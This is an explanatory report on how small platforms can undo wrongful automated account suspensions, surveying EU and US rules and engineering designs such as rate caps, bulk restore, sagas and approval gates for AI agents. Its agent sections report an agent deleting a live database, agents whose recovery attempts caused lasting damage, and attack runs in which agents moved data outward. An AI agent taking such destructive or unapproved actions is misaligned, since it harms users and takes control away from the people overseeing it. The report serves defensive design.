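Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from the complaint system. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a page from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, gives the limits. A micro enterprise has fewer than 10 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

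Suppose the invented marketplace has 30 employees, a turnover of €3 million and users in the EU.

| Duty under the DSA | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Send a statement of reasons for a suspension | Yes |
| Give users a contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools | Yes |
| Explain in its terms how it uses algorithms and human review in moderation | Yes |
| Let people report illegal content | Yes |
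| Tell regulators its number of users on request | Yes |
| Run an internal complaint system with human involvement | No |
| Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | No |
| Publish an annual report on moderation | No |

The DSA requires the startup to explain the suspension and let the seller write to a person, but it doesn't require that person to reconsider the suspension.

A company that outgrows the exemption keeps it for another 12 months, according to the text Prighter reproduces. Under the EU's definition, it also has to exceed the limits for two accounting years in a row before it stops counting as small. If the marketplace grows to 60 employees in January 2027 and stays there, it loses its status at the end of 2028 and needs a complaint system only at the end of 2029. At 99 wrongful suspensions a day, it would wrongly suspend about 108,000 people in those three years. (A startup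 that belongs to a larger group usually has to count the group's staff and revenue too, so it may never have been exempt.)

The marketplace's sellers have further rights as businesses under the EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019. Even a small marketplace must give them reasons for a suspension and, if it revokes the suspension, reinstate them without undue delay and restore access to their data. The regulation also requires a complaint system, but again exempts small companies from this requirement. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that EU governments now want to repeal parts of the regulation.

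### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions made solely by automated means, has no such exemption. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, explains that the article generally bans these decisions, with exceptions such as when a contract makes one necessary or the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on either of those exceptions must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more for complex cases.

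A five-person startup that the DSA doesn't require to run a complaint system may still owe the T-shirt seller a human review under the GDPR. The marketplace's founder, whose queue reached 260 days after a month of appeals, would miss the deadline for most of those appeals.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a shop that provides most of a person's income would probably qualify, but losing an account used to post jokes might not. The article protects individuals, not companies, so a business like Belo could not have used it when Anthropic suspended its accounts. It also does not apply if a person has genuinely taken part in the decision, which tempts companies to have someone click an approval button without reviewing the decision.

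Article 32 of the GDPR concerns accidents like the one at PocketOS. It requires companies that hold personal data to take appropriate security measures, including, where appropriate, regular testing and the ability to restore access to the data promptly after a technical incident. A startup of any size with customers' names in its database may therefore need working backups by law, though what counts as appropriate depends partly on cost and risk.

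The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says an early draft by EU governments appeared to drop that change. But the Council of the EU's June *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still seems to let a company automate a decision that a person could have made. The present Article 22 remains in force. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

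### Couriers, drivers and high-risk AI

People who find work through an app get the strongest protection, at least on paper. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

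That last duty would have required the marketplace to fix its faulty rule as well as reinstate the person who complained. Small companies have to comply too. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four criteria for a digital labour platform, and none of them concerns size.

But a directive generally binds private companies only after a country has written it into national law, and most countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, names Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the only ones that met it. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft by late November. The Commission can take late countries to court, which could lead to fines, but in the meantime couriers who lose their accounts in most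 of the EU still have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions the ability to override or reverse an output. The EU postponed this duty in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, workforce management and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date will fall under these rules only if its design later changes significantly.

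Article 14 will also leave out most of the decisions described so far, because it covers only high-risk systems. Software that ends a courier's contract counts as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A marketplace's spam filter normally doesn't, and the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Where the article does apply, it gives the company's staff the power to intervene but gives the affected person no right to appeal.

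### Payment errors and platform accounts in the United States

American law is much stricter about a wrong payment than about a wrong suspension. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its regulations, a customer generally has 60 days after receiving a statement to report an error, such as a payment they never authorised. The provider has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime. Some cases, such as those involving new accounts, can take longer. Once the provider confirms an error, it has one business day to correct it. If it finds none, it can take the credit back after explaining why.

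Provisional credit means the company bears the cost of a slow investigation. Suppose the marketplace had to reinstate anyone whose appeal it hadn't decided within ten business days, or about two weeks. With 58 appeals arriving each day and one founder reviewing six, it would have restored nearly 750 accounts by day 30, about 516 for honest users and 232 for abusers. The prospect of readmitting so many abusers would give the founders a strong reason to hire a reviewer.

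These deadlines apply when a thief takes $300 from a seller's payment account, but generally not when the payment company wrongly freezes an account with $300 in it.

In *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2020), Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, argues for narrowing the gap between credit card companies and credit bureaus, which must give timely notice and investigate disputes reasonably, and platforms, which have "almost unfettered discretion". Amazon, for instance, often removes sellers because of accusations, some of them fabricated, by competitors or customers. A removed seller may lose the whole business.

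Van Loo proposes similar federal rules for large platforms, with options such as limits on closing accounts, an independent appeals board and class actions by users. Platforms now write their own rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them, and he would take away at least one of these powers. He accepts that there is no rigorous way to calculate whether an extra layer of procedure is worth its cost, and that federal rules are risky because platforms' procedures change quickly.

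The abstract of Van Loo's 2021 version adds the condition that the largest platforms face limited competition. This condition makes the proposal easier to defend but of little use to a startup's customers, since a startup usually has plenty of competitors. A suspended seller may be able to move to another marketplace, though she would lose her reviews and perhaps her unpaid earnings.

### Colorado's law

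Colorado will require human review of some automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Its governor signed the law, SB 26-189, in May 2026 to replace a broader AI law that had never taken effect. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), a company whose software materially influences a refusal or another adverse outcome must explain the decision within 30 days. The person affected can ask the company to correct wrong data and can request a review by a trained person with the authority to override the software.

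The law has no exemption for small businesses, so a three-person startup that uses software to reject tenants or borrowers will need such a reviewer. It covers only education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that content moderation and low-stakes decisions are outside its scope. The law therefore doesn't help the T-shirt seller.

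Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. That threat is weaker for a startup with too little money to pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has so far promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. California's rules start on the same day, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which leaves many systems out.

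### Should small companies be exempt?

The main argument for an exemption is that part of the cost of compliance is fixed. A complaint system that costs $30,000 to build would take 6% of a year's revenue at a company with $500,000 in revenue, and 0.06% at one with $50 million. Even if both companies can obey the rule, it may protect the larger one from new competitors, and users would lose a company they could have moved to. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses, which makes it hard to judge how serious this problem is there.

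The rest of the work depends on how many decisions a company makes. The marketplace's 58 appeals a day take nearly ten hours to review. A platform with the same error rates and only 100 decisions a day would receive about four appeals a week, which one person could review in 40 minutes. A company that makes so few decisions doesn't need much protection from this work.

The harm also depends on the number of decisions. Suppose the marketplace has five employees and the platform, which makes 100 decisions a day, has 60. The marketplace wrongly suspends 99 people a day and the platform about one, yet the DSA requires only the platform to have a complaint system. Counting employees also favours a company that replaces its reviewers with software, because that helps it stay below the 50-employee threshold.

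The turnover limit corrects this only in part. Turbopuffer, with 37 employees and about $100 million in revenue, could be a small enterprise only if its balance sheet stayed within €10 million. But Bluesky had a core team of 20 and no revenue in November 2024, so it probably qualified, despite its millions of users. The DSA ignores the number of users until a platform reaches 45 million a month in the EU, when the exemption ends. (Bluesky offers appeals anyway.)

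Public Knowledge's *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021) argues that dominant platforms should give users due process, but that how seriously a platform can harm a user should matter too. Lawmakers could apply that idea to startups by exempting companies that make few automated decisions with serious effects, however many people they employ. Regulators would then have to trust companies' own counts of those decisions, which are harder to check than payroll records.

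### Whether mandatory complaint systems help

There is little direct evidence that these duties change outcomes. The court order PayPal accepted in its first settlement is one of the few documented examples, and complaints about frozen funds continued after it. But PayPal was growing quickly, so it could have treated each customer better and still received more complaints.

Kwon and Johnson's study of healthcare organisations is also discouraging. It found that early security spending helped less when outside pressure forced organisations to make it. Van Loo, who favours legal rules, has argued elsewhere that some large companies under the right competitive pressure already settle disputes faster than the legal system would, and often with better outcomes.

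Even a complaint system that works well helps only people who complain. The Platform Work Directive's duty to change faulty software could also protect people who never appeal, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

Researchers could run a better test by following platforms as they outgrow the DSA's exemption and comparing them with similar platforms that remain exempt. They would need to check random samples of suspensions from before and after the complaint duty begins, since the number of successful appeals could rise simply because more people had a form to fill in.

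## How a small team can build reversal in from the start

The DSA exempts the 30-person marketplace from running a complaint system, but the company could build one anyway, along with the rest of a reversal path. It should start with the parts that the others depend on, such as a record of which rule suspended each account. Without that record, an engineer can't restore accounts in bulk.

| Order | What to build | Failure it addresses |
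|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of every action, with the reason, the rule's version and the account's earlier state | Without version numbers, nobody can separate one bad hour's suspensions from months of mostly correct ones |
| 2 | Suspension first, deletion only after a delay | PocketOS's agent deleted a live database in nine seconds |
| 3 | A cap on actions per hour, with a pause when a rule reaches it | The marketplace's bad rule suspended about 83 accounts a minute |
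| 4 | A daily review of a few random actions | A dashboard can show 189 suspensions whether 52% or 76% of them are wrong |
| 5 | A restore function for one account or many | Most people hit by the bad rule never appealed |
| 6 | An appeal route that works without logging in | Anthropic's appeal form requires the login of the banned account |
| 7 | A person with the authority to override the system | OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't reopen a final appeal decision |
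| 8 | Regular rehearsals of restoration | Knight Capital's engineers went back to an older version that no longer worked |

Suspending accounts before deleting them also lets a company use milder penalties. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, recommend time-outs or limits on particular features before a permanent ban. The marketplace could stop a suspicious seller from adding new listings, suspend her only if the problem continues, and keep her data for 60 days after the suspension.

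### The record, the cap and the bulk restore

The first, third and fifth parts fit into a short program. In this pseudocode, "version" means one version of one rule.

```
suspend(account, version, reason):
    if version is on pause:
        add account to review queue; stop
    if version has suspended 50 accounts in the past hour:
        pause version; alert engineer
        add account to review queue; stop
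    save record: time, account, version, reason, score,
                 threshold, state before, state after
    if saving fails: stop
    suspend the account

restore(record, person, why):
    if account no longer matches "state after":
        ask person to decide; stop
    return account to "state before"
    save who restored it, when and why

bulk_restore(version, start, end, person, why):
    for each record of version between start and end:
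        restore(record, person, why)
```

Suppose the bad rule that suspended 5,000 accounts in an hour runs through this program. It reaches its 50th suspension after 36 seconds. The next attempt pauses the rule and alerts the engineer, and the remaining 4,950 accounts go into the review queue without losing access. The engineer restores the 50 suspended accounts with one command and runs the previous version of the rule on all 5,000. The cap reduces the number of honest users who lose their accounts from 4,950 to about 50, and they lose access only until somebody answers the alert.

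The marketplace normally suspends about eight accounts an hour, so a cap of 50 leaves room for busy periods. All its servers have to share one count, because if ten servers each kept their own, the bad rule could suspend 500 accounts before they all reached the cap.

A cap doesn't stop a slow fault. A rule that wrongly suspends 3,000 sellers over three weeks adds only about six suspensions an hour. But this raises the share of suspensions that are wrong from 52% to about 73%, so a daily sample of 20 suspensions would contain roughly 15 errors instead of 10. A cap also doesn't help when one command does all the damage, as at PocketOS.

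Abusers can exploit the cap too. If a spammer opens 1,000 accounts with a script, the program suspends 50 and leaves 950 active until somebody responds, which could take all night. Skeadas and colleagues want mandatory human review before permanent bans, but only for established accounts run by people. They accept that platforms may have to penalise scripted accounts in bulk, because one person can create hundreds of them a second. The marketplace could set a higher cap, such as 500, for accounts less than a day old, and stop queued accounts from posting links until someone has reviewed them. An honest seller who joined that morning would have less protection from suspension, but a bulk restore would still reinstate her account.

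The check at the start of the restore function protects changes made after the suspension. For instance, if a second rule has since suspended the same account for payment fraud, undoing the first suspension shouldn't lift the second. Restoring an old copy can erase later work, so Waghmare and Sufi also tested two safer ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that someone else had since changed. The first restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent, so in this case it left the decision to a person. The second merged the versions, which removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to decide when both had changed the same line.

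### Appeals, overrides and rehearsals

An appeal route can begin as an email address or a contact form. TSPA says this costs extremely little to set up, although reading free-form messages becomes impractical as the number of appeals grows. The form should be on a public page and accept a case number from the suspension notice, so that a seller who can no longer log in can still use it.

The company also has to decide how many times someone may appeal. Suppose each reviewer independently decides 90% of cases correctly. Allowing everyone a second appeal would raise the share of honest appellants who get their accounts back from 90% to 99%, but it would also raise the share of abusers who get theirs back from 10% to 19%. That is a worthwhile trade-off for T-shirt spam, but a payment company might allow a second appeal only if the person has new evidence or the company has since found a fault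 in the rule.

In a very small startup, the engineer who wrote the rule may also be the only person able to lift a suspension. Somebody else, such as a founder or a support worker, should have a restore button they can use without the engineer's permission. This person should see both the seller's explanation and the data the software used.

A restore button that nobody has tested can be worse than none if the founders trust it and let the software act more freely. Waghmare and Sufi found an example in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The usual undo procedure worked when the agent's change was the latest one, so a team that tested only that case would have believed its undo worked. But after a colleague had added another change, the same procedure removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

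The marketplace could rehearse reversals once a month by suspending and restoring 20 test accounts, then checking that their listings, unpaid earnings and access have returned and that the "spammer" label has gone. If restoration fails for 10% of accounts, all 20 tests still have a 12% chance of succeeding. The test accounts should therefore include awkward cases, such as a seller with an open refund or one suspended under two rules.

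### Compensating transactions

To suspend a seller, a marketplace might hide her listings, hold her earnings, and then cancel her open orders and refund the buyers. If the program crashes after the second step, her listings are hidden and her earnings are held, but her orders are still open.

Database researchers worked on this problem decades ago. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long operation into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and giving each a compensating transaction that undoes its effect. They called the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees that it will run either every step,

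T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or some of the steps followed by their compensations in reverse order,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

A compensation cancels a step's effect without necessarily restoring the old data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. Suppose 80 seats were taken before the reservation and two other people have booked since, bringing the total to 83. The compensation has to subtract one, leaving 82. If it restored the old figure of 80, the airline's count would omit the other two passengers.

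A saga doesn't need a compensation for its last step, because the operation is complete once that step succeeds. But the marketplace needs one even for the last step of a suspension, because it may learn weeks later that the seller was honest. It can restore her listings and release her earnings, but it can't make the buyers reorder, so it should cancel orders last, after a person has confirmed the suspension.

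Compensations can also fail. If one contains a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, leaving the system unable to finish the operation or undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing a second version that works differently, or having a programmer repair the fault by hand. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, and a startup with one engineer is likely to choose it most of the time.

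### Undo for AI agents

*SagaLLM* applied sagas to language-model agents in 2025, and later systems have tested undo in several ways. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults in simulated cloud systems. If a repair leaves the system worse, STRATUS reverses it and tries something else. It solved nine of 13 problems this way, compared with three when it retried without first undoing the failed repair and two when it had only one attempt. In this small test, undo therefore made the agents better at their task as well as safer.

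STRATUS refuses any action that has no known undo. It moves files to a backup location instead of deleting them, and limits each attempt to 20 commands. A startup could adopt all three rules. But STRATUS also relies on alerts and failed requests to detect when a repair has made things worse, and a wrongful suspension usually triggers no alert.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs an agent's actions and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as a tool that books a flight with one that cancels it. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs, the researchers' rebuilt version of SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three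 runs.

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they suggest that a better model won't necessarily make undo reliable. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, and RAC uses a language model to work this out only if they haven't, as in this test. A list written by hand could be safer. RAC also treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because the tools that nobody can reverse are the ones that most need a person's approval, so STRATUS's refusal is the better rule for a startup to copy.

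*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that handles an agent's actions according to whether anyone can undo them. It lets the agent book a hotel immediately and cancels the booking if a later step fails, but holds emails and money transfers until the whole task is ready to finish. When faults hit 30% of tool calls in a set of retail tasks, agents using Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects. Most alternatives managed 0–7%, although a simpler method that replays the task from saved checkpoints reached 53%, a statistical tie. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. It can block emails this way only if the developer has labelled email as irreversible.

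Without such a system, agents can do harm when they try to continue after a failure. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after changing some data. They estimate that about 25% of the agents' attempts to continue did harm that remained at the end of the run, with a plausible range of 16–34%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. In others, the agent emptied the user's existing shopping cart or ordered the wrong product. Of all 51 harmful recoveries they examined, including some where they couldn't confirm the original change, agents left the damage in place in 49.

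The rate was about 30% for models released before 2025 and 15% for newer ones, though nearly all the newer cases came from one model, gpt-oss-20b. Even the lower rate is too high for a startup to rely on the agent that caused a fault to improvise the repair, and ordinary code that works from the action record is easier to test. Published evidence on how well agents recover is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback function in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and none that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

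### Actions that need approval first

Some actions have effects that no restore function can undo. Garcia-Molina and Salem mention firing a missile, and also sending a letter, for which the best compensation is a second letter explaining the problem. Someone who has read a leaked list of addresses can't unread it. A bank told that a seller is a fraudster may keep treating her as one after the marketplace apologises.

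Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples here come from the marketplace.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a seller's history | Act freely |
| Restorable | Changing a private note that the system has saved | Act, then tell someone |
| Compensable | Giving a refund within a known limit | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
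| Hard to recover | Suspending an account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Telling a bank that a seller is a fraudster | Never act without a person's approval |

Waghmare and Sufi put changes to people's access in the fourth class. To follow the rule for that class strictly, the marketplace would need someone to approve all 189 suspensions a day. It could instead let software suspend accounts temporarily, within the cap, and require approval only before a permanent ban.

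Irreversible actions should be rare enough for a person to read each case properly. If the marketplace reports five sellers a day to banks or other companies for suspected fraud, checking each case for ten minutes takes 50 minutes a day. The marketplace can also leave its suspicions out of other messages. A buyer needs to know that an order won't arrive, but not that the company suspects the seller of fraud.

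The order of an agent's actions also matters. Reading a customer list is harmless until the agent sends something to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs that included attacks, the rule would have paused the agent before all 29 harmful actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval for every change. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule. It caught the 11 additional harmful actions only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so a startup that lets its agents browse without approval wouldn't get this benefit.

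Approval is more useful when the person approving an action can see what undoing it would involve. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so somebody can inspect them first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it can't reverse, because an undo button that seems to cover everything may lead people to approve too much.

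### What Google Ads' results suggest

Google's *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* reports that the company has reduced incorrect suspensions by over 80%, handles appeals 70% faster and resolves 99% of them within 24 hours. PPC Land's *Google Ads improves accuracy of account suspensions* (2025) dates the announcement to 13 November 2025 and adds that Google suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024.

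Google gave no starting figure for incorrect suspensions. At 2024 volume, an 80% cut would leave about 78,000 a year if 1% of that year's suspensions were wrong, and about 784,000 if 10% were. Google also didn't explain how it decides that a suspension was incorrect. If it counts successful appeals, the number could fall because reviewers had become stricter about granting them.

Google can resolve an appeal without reinstating the account. Under its rules, it reinstates accounts only in compelling circumstances, and some advertisers who fail identity verification three times can't appeal, so they presumably don't count towards the 99%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Advertiser Suspension Improvements* (2025) quotes Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, as saying the company had been working to improve appeals for "trusted advertisers", so new advertisers may have gained less.

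A small firm can't conclude that it would get the same results as Google by adding AI to its detection. Google clarified its policies, changed its detection and improved its appeals over the same few months, so outsiders can't tell which change contributed most to the results. Google also has far more past cases to learn from than a small firm does.

The results suggest that accuracy and speed can improve together, since fewer wrongful suspensions lead to fewer appeals. The marketplace receives 58 appeals a day, more than one reviewer can handle. If it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%, from 99 a day to about 20, and people appealed at the same rates, it would receive about 26 appeals a day. One reviewer could answer them all in under four and a half hours. Founders who want to meet Google's 24-hour standard may therefore do better to fix their worst rule before hiring a second reviewer.

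### What it costs

The earlier estimate for a complete reversal path was $30,000, or about 40 days of an engineer's time. If the action record takes four of those days, delayed deletion another four and the cap two, these first three parts cost $7,500. The bulk restore can start as a script that the engineer runs by hand, and the appeal route as an email address. The founders can build polished versions later, when they know which errors are common. General undo software for agents takes more work. Atomix's prototype has about 2,000 lines of code and runs on only one machine, so a startup with a few risky tools would do better to block those tools or require approval for them.

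Reviewing decisions can cost more than building the software. Reading 20 suspensions every working day takes about 167 hours a year, which at the engineer's rate is over $15,000. If the marketplace did this for one week each month, it would spend about $3,750 a year and still get a monthly estimate of its error rate. In the other weeks, reading five suspensions a day would take ten minutes and cost about another $3,000 a year. Five a day is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but a new rule that was wrong nearly every time would probably show up within days.
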